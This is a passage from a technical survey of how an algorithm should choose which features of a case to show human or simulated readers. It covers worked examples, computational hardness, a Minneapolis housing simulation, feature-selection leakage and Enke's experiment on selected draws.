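In the first example of Guo and Spiess, the whole rule works as a code of this kind. A case has two features. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or some odd number B, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show one feature. It shows the first if the two values add up to an odd number, and the second if the sum is even. With B = 11, the four cases look like this:

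| First feature | Second feature | The algorithm shows | Naive guess for the hidden feature | Naive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | second = 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | first = 1 | 5.5 | 30.25 |
| 0 | 11 | first = 0 | 5.5 | 30.25 |
| 1 | 11 | second = 11 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The sophisticated reader always recovers the whole case, so her loss is zero. If she sees that the first feature is 1, she knows that the sum is odd and that the second feature must be 0. The naive reader does not use the code and loses 15.25 on average. The best rule for the naive reader is to always show the second feature. She then has to guess only the small feature, and her loss is 0.25. The sophisticated reader also loses 0.25 under that rule, because the choice of feature never varies and so carries no information.

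The naive reader's loss under the code is (B² + 1)/8, which grows without limit as B rises, while her loss under the best rule stays at 0.25. To use the code, the designer would have to be very sure that almost none of his readers are naive. With B = 11, the code gives a lower average loss than the fixed rule only if fewer than one reader in 61 is naive.

The code is safer if every reader is slightly naive than if a few are fully naive. Under the code, a reader with degree of naivety χ makes errors χ times as large as a fully naive reader's, so her loss is 15.25χ². This is below the fixed rule's loss of 0.25 as long as χ is less than about 0.13. A mixed crowd with the same average naivety loses more, as with the silent sellers. If 13 per cent are fully naive and the rest are sophisticated, the average loss is about 2, eight times the loss under the fixed rule.

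### Ties and near ties

Guo and Spiess also give an example of the reverse mistake, in which a rule designed for naive readers makes no use of a sophisticated reader's ability to infer what is hidden. Each feature is now 0 or B, again with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm could show the first feature when the two are equal and the second when they differ, which would tell a sophisticated reader both values. If it always shows the first feature instead, she has to guess the second, and with B = 11 she loses 30.25.

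This gap depends on the naive reader doing equally well under every rule that shows one feature. Whichever feature the algorithm shows, she guesses 5.5 for the other and is off by 5.5, for a squared error of 30.25. The code is one of these rules, so a designer who cares only about naive readers could use it without making them any worse off. The sophisticated reader loses out only if the designer happens to pick a different one.

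When one feature has a wider range, no rule is best for both readers. Suppose the first feature is still 0 or 11, but the second is 0 or 12. The only best rule for a naive reader is now to show the second feature every time, which gives a loss of 30.25. The sophisticated reader also loses 30.25 under this rule, but she would still lose nothing under the code. The naive reader would lose 33.125 under the code, because it hides the wider feature half the time.

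A designer should therefore look first for displays that suit a naive reader equally well, and choose among them by a published rule, so that the choice gives a sophisticated reader more information. When the displays are only nearly tied for the naive reader, the designer must judge how many readers are naive. In the last example, the code raises a naive reader's loss by 2.875 and lowers a sophisticated reader's by 30.25, so it gives the lower average loss unless more than 91 per cent of readers are naive.

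### Showing surprises or a fixed set

Much existing software shows the same fields for every case. To compare this with highlighting, Guo and Spiess consider a large number of independent yes/no features. A naive reader guesses each hidden feature at its probability p, so hiding it adds (1 − p)² to her loss if the answer is yes and p² if it is no. The best algorithm for her shows the most surprising values, meaning those furthest from their probabilities.

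A designer who must choose one set for all cases should instead pick the features with the highest variance, p(1 − p), meaning those with p closest to one half. The two methods can favour opposite features. An allergy that one patient in a hundred has would be among the last features chosen for a fixed set, but a highlighting algorithm would show it early for a patient who has it.

Suppose there are 100 features, each with a 0.3 probability of being yes, and the algorithm can show 10 of them. About 30 features are yes. A reader who sees nothing has an expected loss of 0.21 per feature, or 21 in total.

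- A fixed set of ten removes 2.1 of this and leaves 18.9.
- If the algorithm shows ten features whose answer is yes, it removes an error of 0.7² = 0.49 for each, and a naive reader's loss falls to 16.1.
- All the yeses are equally surprising, so the algorithm is free to show the first ten it meets as it goes down the list. A sophisticated reader then knows that every feature it passed over is a no. There are about 23 of these, and her loss falls to 14.0.

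The tie-breaking rule matters here too. If the algorithm picked ten of the yeses at random, the sophisticated reader would learn only that the hidden features contain fewer yeses than usual. Dividing by the number of features gives the loss per feature, which approaches these values as the number grows:

| The algorithm shows | Naive reader | Sophisticated reader |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tenth of the features | 0.189 | 0.189 |
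| Yeses picked at random | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| The first yeses on the list | 0.161 | 0.140 |

The advantage of showing surprises rather than a fixed set grows with the space available. When there is almost room for all the yeses, a sophisticated reader's loss approaches zero, a naive reader's approaches 0.063, and the loss with a fixed set approaches 0.147. The naive reader's loss stays above zero because she gives each hidden feature a 30 per cent chance of being a yes, although almost none is.

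Showing surprising values also works well when features vary continuously. For example, a designer might have room to show one of two independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Always showing the same feature leaves a loss of 1. The best rule for a naive reader is to show whichever value is further from zero, which reduces the loss to about 0.36. A sophisticated reader has the same loss under this rule, because the hidden value is equally likely to be positive or negative.

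To look for a rule that suits the sophisticated reader better, Guo and Spiess use a computer to alternate between finding the best guesses for a given rule and finding the best rule for those guesses. The resulting rule is an intricate map of which feature to show where, with a loss of about 0.28. The search may not have found the lowest possible loss. The simple rule already reduces the loss by 0.64, and the intricate one reduces it by only another 0.08 for readers who have mastered it.

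### When showing less helps

Seeing one more feature never hurts a naive reader if the features are independent, but it can if they are correlated, because the true value of one feature can push her guess about another in the wrong direction.

Guo and Spiess illustrate this with two yes/no features that are never both present. For example, a house might have damp, a bad roof, or neither, each with probability 1/3. The algorithm can report on one of the two defects. If the house has neither and the algorithm reports nothing, a naive reader keeps her prior of 1/3 for each defect, and her loss is 2/9. If it truthfully reports no damp, she raises the probability of a bad roof to 1/2, and her loss is 1/4. The report removes her error about the damp but increases her error about the roof by more.

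The best rule for her is to name the defect if there is one and otherwise say nothing. Her average loss is then 2/27, compared with 1/12 if the algorithm has to report something about every house. Silence does not harm the sophisticated reader, who knows that the algorithm would have named any defect and so concludes that there is none. Silence is good news here, unlike a seller's silence. If the algorithm had room for both features, it should show both.

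Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks more generally which readers can count on gaining from more information. He considers readers whose belief is some fixed distortion of the correct one. Among these, only a reader who follows Bayes' rule is never harmed by more information in any decision and always benefits from it in some decision.

The harm is easiest to see in a reader who overreacts. Suppose she gains 20 by acting if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so she should act only when the claim's probability is above 0.6. She starts at 0.5 and does nothing. A message should then raise her belief to 0.5625, which is still too low, but she raises it to 0.625 and acts. Her average loss from acting on this message is 1.875. A reader who underreacts is never worse off than with no information, but may do worse with more information than with less.

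A naive reader does not quite fit this class, because the error in her belief depends on the selection rule. Two displays that should produce the same belief can therefore mislead her by different amounts. The argument is still a useful warning against assuming that true information is always harmless.

Overlap between sources can also justify withholding information. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses people who combine their own evidence with a signal from an AI and ignore the correlation between the two. It recommends withholding the signal when the AI is weak, showing it when the AI complements the person, and letting the AI decide alone once it is strong enough.

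### Choosing a rule without knowing the reader

A designer who doesn't know which type is reading might look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Under any given rule, a sophisticated reader who knows the rule does at least as well as a naive one, so the worst-case loss is always the naive reader's. Minimizing it therefore means designing for the naive reader. Guo and Spiess also recommend rules designed for naive readers because they are much easier to compute.

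But the worst-case criterion doesn't account for how much the sophisticated reader gives up. When the features have ranges 11 and 12, it favors the fixed rule, which lowers a naive reader's loss by 2.875 and raises a sophisticated reader's by 30.25. A designer could instead minimize the largest regret, where regret is how much more a reader loses than under the best rule for her type. The largest regret is 2.875 for the code and 30.25 for the fixed rule, so he would choose the code. In the first example, the largest regret is 15 for the code and 0.25 for the fixed rule, so the designer would reject the code under either criterion. The case for designing for naive readers is strongest when the code hides something large, as it does in that example.

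The choice of criterion matters less in a related problem from *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026), where the sender is a platform that wants users to accept an offer. The platform can give all sufficiently good offers the same badge and reveal the quality of the rest. Users draw the correct conclusion from the badge but act on it with some randomness, and the platform doesn't know how much.

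If all users were fully rational, the platform would extend the badge to weaker offers until a user who saw it was only just willing to accept. A user who acts with some randomness accepts such an offer only half the time. A platform that doesn't know how rational its users are should therefore give the badge to fewer offers. This holds whether the platform cares about its worst-case payoff, its regret, or the share it earns of what it could earn if it knew. Feng and colleagues prove that the best badge always earns at least 89.96 per cent of that amount, while the badge designed for fully rational users may earn only 50 per cent.

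In that model, less rational users should get more information, whereas the house example shows that a naive reader may need less. The results differ because the mistakes differ. Random choice makes a weak recommendation less persuasive, so the platform strengthens it. A naive reader draws a wrong conclusion from the display itself, and more information can make the error worse.

The worst-case argument also depends on the sophisticated reader knowing the current rule, including every change to it. Suppose a software update reverses the code in the first example, so that the algorithm shows the first feature when the sum is even, and nobody tells her. She now gets the hidden feature wrong every time and loses 61 on average. The naive reader still loses 15.25, and someone who saw nothing would lose 30.5.

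Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two ways such a mismatch can arise. In their setting, a person (the sender) gives a demonstration, and a robot (the reader) has to work out from it what the person wants. A "literal" robot assumes that the person simply did what suited them, while a "pedagogic" robot assumes that they chose the demonstration to teach.

In one example, a robot doesn't know whether walking on the grass is allowed, and it sees a person take the pavement. When grass is allowed, people who are not teaching take either route equally often, while teachers always cross the grass to show that they can. If the robot initially thought both possibilities equally likely, a literal robot, which assumes the person is not teaching, now puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, puts it at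 zero.

Whenever sender and reader share a goal, taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating someone who isn't teaching as a teacher. The proof has two steps:

1. A teacher picks demonstrations with a literal robot in mind, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching.
2. With someone who isn't teaching, the literal robot's assumption is correct, so it does at least as well as the pedagogic one.

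Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from sixty people who had moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Some had only their own score to consider, while others knew that a learner would watch. The robots had to infer which tile colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan attribute this to variation in how much people teach, which hurts a reader who relies on being taught.

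A literal robot resembles a naive reader because both interpret what they see as if it had not been chosen to help them. The result therefore supports designing displays that work when readers take them at face value. It doesn't show that readers who know the selection rule should ignore it.

### What the reader already knows

A doctor who looks at a highlighted file has usually met the patient too, and the designer may not know what she learned there. Guo and Spiess prove that if she is sophisticated, the rule that is best for a reader with no private information also has the smallest worst-case loss over everything she might privately know. By the logic of Good's theorem, extra knowledge cannot raise her expected loss, so the designer's worst case is a reader with no private information.

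This guarantee fails for a naive reader because she ignores the algorithm's choice, which is part of what she has observed. Private knowledge can then make her guess worse. In the house example, the algorithm names a defect or reports nothing. Suppose the reader has checked for damp herself. If the house has neither defect, she finds no damp, sees no report and raises the probability of a bad roof to 1/2. Her loss is 1/4, compared with 2/9 without the check. In the other two cases, the algorithm names the defect and her loss is zero with or without the check. An accurate check therefore raises her average loss from 2/27 to 1/12.

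A designer who knew about the check could correct this by reporting that the roof is sound. When readers are naive, he needs to find out what they will already have seen before he decides what to show or withhold.

### Shared goals and the right question

In the model, the designer and reader have the same loss. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) examines a sender who must use true evidence but gains whenever the reader takes one particular action, whatever the facts. Suppose that such a sender, in the first example, wants the reader to accept an offer. She accepts if she expects the second feature to be at least 5. He shows the second feature when it is 11 and the first feature when the second is 0. The naive reader guesses 5.5 whenever she cannot see the second feature, so she always accepts. A sophisticated reader who knows the rule accepts only when the second feature is 11.

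Guo and Spiess point out that a sender who can show only true values has few ways to deceive, the main one being to leave out what matters. This gives readers some protection, but as this example shows, a naive reader may get very little.

Even a well-meaning designer can mislead a reader if he misjudges what she wants to know. Suppose each of the 100 features has a 0.3 probability of being yes, and she cares only about how many are yes, as someone adding up risk factors might. Seeing ten yeses helps her guess each feature, but she expects 30 per cent of the other 90 to be yes as well, so she guesses a total of 37 when the true average is 30. Her squared error averages 70, while a reader who had seen nothing would guess 30 and average 21.

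An algorithm built for this question would usually show her a few yeses among the ten. A display with m yeses leads her to guess 27 + m, so the algorithm would choose m to bring her guess as close as possible to the true total. Her loss would then fall below 4. A display that is good for one question can be bad for another, and a naive reader cannot correct for the difference.

### Readers with the wrong weights, and readers who learn

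The remaining assumption is that the reader knows how features relate to each other and to the outcome. If she is wrong about this, a designer who knows her prior can still use it to predict her guesses, and use his own to judge how good they are. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyze this case for a doctor who gives medical tests the wrong weight.

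In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of independent test results, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The true weight of a test is a, and the doctor's weight is h. If the algorithm leaves the test out, she assumes an average result, which adds a² to her expected squared error. If it includes the test, her wrong weight adds (a − h)² instead. The algorithm should therefore include a test only if a² exceeds (a − h)², which is the same as 2ah > h². For positive a, h must lie between 0 and 2a. Showing her a test helps however much she underrates it, as long as she gets its direction right, but it does harm if she overrates it by more than a factor of two.

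Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The algorithm should leave out test 1, the most informative one. Her loss is 0.0925 if she sees only tests 2 and 3, 0.14 if she sees no tests, and 0.2525 if she sees all three, so showing her everything is worse than showing her nothing. Her mistake is not selection neglect, because the algorithm chooses the same tests for every patient and its choice gives no information about any particular patient. A sophisticated reader with the same weights would do no better.

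The answer changes if the doctor learns from using a test. Suppose one use teaches her the test's true weight. With all three tests, she loses 0.2525 on the first patient and nothing afterwards. With only tests 2 and 3, she loses 0.0925 on the first patient and 0.09 on each later one, because she never learns to read test 1. Over two patients, leaving out test 1 is still better, with a total loss of 0.1825. From the third patient on, the total is lower with all three tests.

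Whether to include test 1 depends on how much the designer cares about later patients. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight of each patient relative to the one before. For this fast learner, test 1 is worth including if 0.09/(1 − δ) exceeds 0.25, which requires δ above 0.64. Noti and colleagues prove that the designer should choose more informative tests when later patients carry more weight or the learner learns faster. They also prove that some fixed set of tests, used from the first patient on, is as good as any sequence that changes over time.

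The designer may be wrong about the true weights or the doctor's weights, but because the doctor makes the prediction, his errors matter only if they change which tests he selects. If he underestimates the true weight of test 3 by slightly more than 0.025, he will wrongly leave it out, but this adds only 0.0075 to her loss. He would include test 1 by mistake, adding 0.16 to her loss, only if he overestimated its weight by more than 0.1.

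The result that a fixed set is enough depends on the features being independent. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) let the doctor infer the missing results from those she sees. If she always sees chest X-rays and blood cultures, she can estimate a patient's oxygen level from them, but she never learns how much weight to give it. They prove that with any correlation between features, there are learning patterns for which even the best fixed set does arbitrarily badly as the designer becomes more patient.

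In the simplest case, two tests matter equally, the doctor starts by giving both zero weight, and her error about a test's weight shrinks by the same factor each time she sees that test. If the error halves each time and δ is 0.9, the algorithm should keep showing one test when the correlation between the two is below about 0.36 and alternate between them when it is higher. With more tests that differ in importance, the best algorithm generally varies its choice at first, so that the doctor learns the weights, and then settles on one set of tests.

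## Computing what to show, and a simulation on house listings

A designer can work out by hand what to show when a case has two or three features. A house listing or a patient's file has dozens, so the designer needs a computer to find the best rule. Finding it can be far harder when the reader is sophisticated than when the reader is naive, because the computer has to consider all the cases together.

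### Why the cases depend on each other

Suppose the reader has to guess a number that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 6 or 10. The algorithm can show one of two features, and both equal 0 in all four cases. A naive reader learns nothing from seeing a 0. A sophisticated reader can tell from which feature is shown which of two groups the number belongs to, and she guesses the group's average. The best rule shows one feature for 1 and 2 and the other for 6 and 10, so she guesses 1.5 or 8, and her squared errors over the four cases add up to 8.5.

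If the largest number is 20 instead of 10, the same grouping gives a total of 98.5. Grouping 6 with 1 and 2 now gives a much better total of 14. The algorithm should therefore show a different feature when the number is 6, although that case has not changed.

If the reader has to guess only one number in each case, the computer can easily find the best grouping by sorting the numbers and trying each place to cut. With many numbers in each case, there is no single order to sort by. The computer must instead divide points in a many-dimensional space into two clusters, so that the sum of the squared distances from the points to the centre of their cluster is as small as possible. This problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method that always solved it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. No such method is known, and most computer scientists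 believe none exists.

Guo and Spiess prove that highlighting for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard too, even if every feature is yes/no and the algorithm can show only one. Their proof turns any two-cluster problem into a highlighting problem. As in the example, two features are 0 in every case to be grouped. Each of the other possible messages is used by an extra case, and the loss from sharing one of those messages is so large that the best rule never assigns one to an original case. That leaves two messages for the original cases, and the best rule divides those cases exactly as the best clustering would.

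Fifty cases can be split into two groups in about 560 trillion ways. Aman, Karthik and Punna (2024), in *On connections between k-coloring and Euclidean k-means*, give an exact method that is faster than trying them all, but ten more cases still multiply its running time by about 240. They also point out that when the number of clusters is fixed, fast methods can get as close as one likes to the best clustering. The hardness proof therefore doesn't rule out good approximations. But these methods don't directly apply to highlighting, because the number of messages grows with the number of features and the algorithm can use a message only in cases where it is true.

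*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* shows that choosing evidence is also computationally intractable for a sender who wants to persuade and commits to a rule in advance.

The best code is hard to compute, but software can find useful codes by trial and error if the reader is also software. In one common design, a selector program picks a few features of each case and a predictor program guesses the outcome from them. Engineers train the two together and penalize the selector for each feature it shows. *Have We Learned to Explain* (2021) proves that when the features determine the outcome and there are at least as many features as possible outcomes, the best-scoring pair shows at most one feature per case. The choice of feature then encodes the outcome. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) cites an experiment in which such a pair classified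 images of digits with 96 per cent accuracy from a single pixel.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. The temperature matters every day, but a selector can leave it out on all warm days, and the predictor learns that a missing temperature means 20°C or more. A predictor that trains on thousands of cases alongside the selector becomes a sophisticated reader of that one selector. A person who sees the same displays without this training has no way to know what a missing temperature means.

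### One case at a time

For a naive reader, the computer can solve each case separately by trying every permitted display. With 43 features and room for three, there are

1 + 43 + 903 + 12,341 = 13,288

possible sets, including the empty one. For 1,521 homes this means about 20 million calculations, which is quick. With room for ten features, the number of sets per home rises to 2.7 billion.

The naive problem is therefore easy only if the display stays small. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard* (2024) considers a sender who may report any number of facts to a reader who updates only on the facts reported. Deciding whether some selection would raise the reader's belief in a claim to a given level is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but a proposed selection is quick to check. A designer who wants the reader to believe a true claim must solve the same problem.

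For larger displays, Guo and Spiess use a greedy method, which builds the display one feature at a time:

1. Start with an empty display and calculate the reader's loss in this case.
2. For each feature not yet on display, calculate what the loss would be if the algorithm added it.
3. Add the feature that lowers the loss most, then return to step 2.
4. Stop when the display is full or when no single addition would lower the loss.

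To choose ten features out of 43, this method examines at most 385 additions. Stopping early in step 4 lets it withhold a fact that would mislead a naive reader, as in the earlier example of the house that has damp, a bad roof or neither.

The greedy method can fail on the same house. Suppose the house is sound and the method can now report both features. Reporting either feature alone would still raise the reader's loss, so the method stops without reporting either, although reporting both would reduce the loss to zero.

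Removing the stopping rule fixes this example but not the underlying problem. In another example from Guo and Spiess, a case has three yes/no features, and the four possible cases are 000, 100, 110 and 011, all equally likely. The algorithm can show two features. For the case 100, the best first step is to show the third feature, which leaves a loss of 2/9, compared with 1/4 for either of the others. But adding either of the others then raises the loss to 1/4, whereas showing the first two features together would have identified the case.

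Researchers face the same difficulty in a related problem, where software chooses which test to order next before seeing its result. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) gives the example of two coin tosses and an outcome that depends on whether they differ. Neither toss alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) gives an example in which one feature indicates which of the others contains the answer. Any method that scores each feature by its own relation to the outcome will fail to pick the indicator first, even though the indicator is needed to know which feature to look at next.

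Greedy methods are safer when each feature is worth less the more the reader has already seen. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* proves that average information about the outcome has this property if the features are independent of each other once the outcome is known.

An even faster method is the earlier rule of showing the most surprising values. Guo and Spiess prove that it stays close to the best for a naive reader who has to guess every feature, as long as the features are nearly independent. Let d be the number of features, k the number shown and R the widest range of any feature. If seeing up to k features never moves the expected value of a hidden one by more than ε, the surprise rule adds at most

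2(d − k)(2Rε + ε²)

to the smallest possible loss. With 100 yes/no features and ten on display, this is 0.36 for ε = 0.001 and 3.6 for ε = 0.01. In the earlier example with 100 features, the naive reader's loss was 16.1, so the guarantee says little unless the dependence is very weak.

### The housing simulation

Guo and Spiess tried these methods on data about 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area from the 2021 and 2023 rounds of the American Housing Survey. Each home has 44 features, including its size, number of rooms, heating, condition, neighbourhood ratings and market value as reported by the owner. The algorithm can show any of the 44 except the market value.

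No human readers took part. The simulated naive reader starts with a Gaussian prior, which treats all 44 features as jointly following a bell curve, with averages and correlations taken from the same homes. When she sees some features, she estimates the rest from these correlations. Her loss for a home is

½ × (error in value)² / variance of value + ½ × weighted average of (error in feature)² / variance of feature

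where value is on a logarithmic scale. The weights in the second part come from a regression of value on the other features. Guo and Spiess scale the average loss so that it is 1 for a reader who sees nothing.

They compare showing the same features for every home with choosing the features home by home:

| Features shown | Same for every home | Chosen by the greedy method | Chosen by trying every set |
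|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7616 | 0.3917 | 0.3917 |
| 2 | 0.6484 | 0.2920 | 0.2793 |
| 3 | 0.5754 | 0.2494 | 0.2278 |
| 10 | 0.3851 | 0.1603 | – |
| All 43 | 0.2363 | 0.2363 | 0.2363 |

Choosing features separately for each home roughly halves the loss when one feature is shown and more than halves it when ten are shown. When the greedy method can show up to all 43 features and stop early, it shows a median of 25, and the loss falls to 0.1322.

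Overlap between features matters under both approaches. The best fixed set of three features is the home's size, the type of building and whether the owner also owns the lot. If the algorithm instead ranks features by how useful each is alone, it fills the display with measures of size, such as the numbers of bathrooms and rooms, and the loss with three features rises from 0.5754 to 0.6908. Ranking features separately for each home has the same weakness. With ten features, its loss is 0.3020, compared with 0.1603 for the greedy method.

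The surprise rule does worse than a fixed set here, with a loss of 0.9291 when showing one feature and 0.4596 when showing ten. It doesn't account for how features are related or how much each affects the loss, so it can show an unusual but unimportant detail.

### Can ten features beat all 43?

In the table, a reader who sees ten features has a lower loss than one who sees all 43. Guo and Spiess explain this as a real-world case in which withholding information helps a naive reader. In their view, features only weakly related to a house's value add noise to her estimate.

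The loss function points to a different explanation. A reader who sees all 43 features makes no errors about them, so her loss of 0.2363 comes entirely from the value. Since the value has half the weight in the loss function, her estimates leave 47 per cent of its variation unexplained. With ten features her loss is 0.1603, so she would leave at most 32 per cent unexplained and would estimate the value better from those ten than from all 43.

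The loss from the fixed list falls at every display size that Guo and Spiess report, so the extra features do not seem to be merely noise. If they were, they should also do harm when the algorithm adds them for every home. An extra feature can still make the estimate worse for a particular home by pushing it away from that home's actual value, but the algorithm can identify these homes only if it has access to their values.

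Guo and Spiess define the loss for a home by comparing the reader's estimate with that home's reported value. The greedy method picks the feature that lowers this loss most, so the reported value helps determine which features the reader sees, even though the value itself is never shown.

A small example shows how much this can achieve. Suppose a garden and a garage each raise a home's value by 1 or lower it by 1, depending on their condition, and luck raises or lowers it by another 1. All combinations are equally likely. A reader who sees both features is always wrong by 1 because of luck, so her loss is 1. Now let the algorithm use the value to choose what she sees:

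- If the two features point in opposite directions, the value is 1 or −1. The algorithm shows only the one that points the right way, and her loss is zero.
- If both features are good, the value is 3 or 1. The algorithm shows both when it is 3, for a loss of 1, and only one when it is 1, for a loss of zero. The same holds in reverse if both are bad.

Her average loss falls to 1/4, even though her model of the market is exactly right and neither feature is noise. An algorithm that didn't know the value couldn't do better than showing her both features.

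Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove the general result for probability forecasts under logarithmic loss. Selected features can predict the outcome better on average than the full set only if they were chosen with knowledge of that outcome. Without that knowledge, no forecast can beat, on average, the correct one based on all the features. The same argument works for squared loss. They illustrate how a selection can mislead with a hospital note recording that a patient "denies chest pain". If the display leaves out "denies", a patient whose chance of readmission is 55 per cent might appear to have an 80 per cent chance.

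A tool for buyers would not know what a home is worth, and if it did, it could simply show the figure. The simulation is therefore no reason to expect that ten features would beat all 43 in practice. It also overstates the benefit of choosing features separately for each home, because the algorithm chooses them using the home's value, which a fixed list cannot do. If the Gaussian model were right, no tool without the value could bring the loss below 0.2363, so with ten features the improvement over the fixed list would be at most 0.149, compared with the reported 0.225. This argument gives no useful limit for one feature, and Guo and Spiess do not report a version in which the algorithm lacks the value.

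Such a version would be simple to run. The algorithm could choose features using the value it predicts from all 43, and the researchers could then score the reader against the reported values of homes not used to fit the model. The theoretical part of Guo and Spiess's paper already uses the predicted value as the target. With that target, a reader who had the right model and saw all 43 features would have no loss, so showing ten could at best do equally well. Withholding features could still help a reader whose model is wrong, as it helps the doctor who gives a test too much weight.

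Using a prediction removes one problem, but it may still mislead the reader. Jethani and colleagues show that a prediction can look more certain than it is if the software selects the features that best support it. In their example, a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52 per cent and highlights the parts of the notes that suggest the patient will die. A clinician starting a shift, with no time to read the rest, may miss facts that suggest the patient will survive.

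### A rule that both readers interpret alike

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a stricter remedy for selector programs, which is to prevent leakage. By their definition, a selection rule leaks if knowing that it chose the displayed features changes the probability of the outcome or of any hidden feature. Without leakage, naive and sophisticated readers reach the same belief. A rule avoids leakage exactly when the chance of each display depends only on the values it shows. This is the coarsening-at-random condition from the dice example.

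Their method chooses features one at a time and uses only the values already on display to decide what to add or whether to stop. It cannot remove a feature once it has been chosen. In a test on images of clothing, classification was more accurate with six patches chosen this way than with ten patches in the same places for every image.

They also tested four existing methods on an artificial problem small enough to calculate the best performance possible without leakage. All four exceeded this limit, which proves that they leaked. One predicted the outcome perfectly from two features, although the outcome depended on ten.

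Under this remedy, the method must choose the first feature without using any information about the case. If every combination of values is possible and there is room for only one feature, it can do no better than a fixed choice. On the Minneapolis homes, that would mean losing the whole improvement from 0.7616 to 0.3917. To help a naive reader, a designer can instead let the algorithm use the hidden features, which a real tool would have, as long as it doesn't use the unknown value.

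### The simulated sophisticated reader

Guo and Spiess also simulated a reader who allows for selection. They drew 100,000 artificial homes from the Gaussian model, rounded each feature to a value that occurs in the survey, and ran the greedy method on all of them. When this reader sees a display, she finds the artificial homes that produced the same display and guesses their average.

| Homes on which she is tested | Features shown | Naive reader | Sophisticated reader |
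|---|---|---|---|
| The same artificial homes | 1 | 0.4221 | 0.3407 |
| The same artificial homes | 3 | 0.2750 | 0.1070 |
| New artificial homes | 1 | 0.4170 | 0.3389 |
| New artificial homes | 3 | 0.2710 | 0.2293 |
| Real homes | 1 | 0.3917 | 0.4393 |
| Real homes | 3 | 0.2494 | 0.2637 |

The sophisticated reader does better than the naive reader on artificial homes. With three features, she loses much of her advantage on new homes, because few artificial homes share any one display and she learns the quirks of those few. With one feature, her advantage stays about the same on new homes.

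On real homes, the sophisticated reader is worse off than the naive reader because her model fits the data poorly. She has learned what the algorithm's choices mean when all features follow a bell curve, but many real features are counts or yes/no answers. Guo and Spiess add that overfitting may contribute.

Her success on artificial homes also depends partly on the algorithm's access to the value. With three features, her loss on new artificial homes is 0.2293, slightly less than the 0.2363 that remains on real homes with all 43 features. If the fitted model leaves the same share of value unexplained on both, she must be learning something about the value from the algorithm's choice of features, and a tool without access to the value could not provide that information. The model's poor fit cannot explain the result, because the artificial homes come from the model itself.

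## Experiments in which a computer selects the information

Simulated readers make only the mistakes that a programmer gives them. To find out which mistakes people make, experimenters have had a computer select information for human readers. In the cleanest design, the experimenter explains the selection rule and the computer has no stake in the answer. The reader then knows the rule and has no motives to guess at, so any remaining error is one of inference.

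### Six draws and a first guess

Enke ran an experiment of this kind at the University of Bonn. A computer draws six numbers, with replacement, from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the subject has to estimate their average. She sees one draw and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows her all the other draws on the side she guessed. If there are fewer than three of these, it adds random draws from the other side to make three. The rule imitates a news source that favours what its audience already believes. Subjects had to answer questions about the rule correctly before they could start.

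Under this rule, a subject can easily allow for the hidden draws. If she guessed "above", each of them must be 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average. If she guessed "below", they average 130. Seventy-four subjects faced this rule. A control group of 38 others saw the same draws, plus a 70 for each hidden low draw and a 130 for each hidden high one. Both groups had the same information, but the control group only had to average the numbers on the screen.

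In the first task, the subject sees 130 and normally guesses "above". The computer then shows her 130, 150 and 70, and two low draws stay hidden. The possible answers are:

- sophisticated: (480 + 2 × 70)/6 = 103.3
- naive: (480 + 2 × 100)/6 = 113.3
- visible-only: 480/4 = 120

The median answer was 110, compared with 103 in the control group. Both hidden draws were 50, so the true average was 96.7. If the computer picked an estimate for payment, the subject earned €18 minus 0.2 times her squared error, but never less than zero. The sophisticated answer would have earned €9.11, while the median answer of 110 would have earned nothing.

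The pattern varied across the eight tasks, five of which appear below:

| Visible draws | Sophisticated | Naive | Visible-only | Median, control group | Median, selected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130, 130, 150, 70 | 103.3 | 113.3 | 120 | 103 | 110 |
| 150, 110, 150, 110 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 110 | 120 |
| 50, 90, 50, 130 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 80 | 96.5 | 90 |
| 110, 150, 90, 50 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
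| 150, 110, 130, 70 | 100 | 110 | 115 | 100 | 110 |

Subjects who saw selected draws could expect to earn €6.33 from their estimates, 39 per cent less than the €10.32 in the control group. Their naivety averaged 0.49 on Enke's scale, where an answer based only on the visible draws scores 1. A perfectly naive reader would have averaged 0.73 over these eight tasks. Enke repeated the treatment with 75 new subjects and found an average of 0.50. Subjects in the main design estimated two averages at once. Another 75 subjects estimated one at a time, and their naivety still averaged 0.42.

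### Two groups of readers

The individual answers suggest that some people allow for the hidden draws while others ignore them, even though the median answer in two rows of the table is exactly the naive one.

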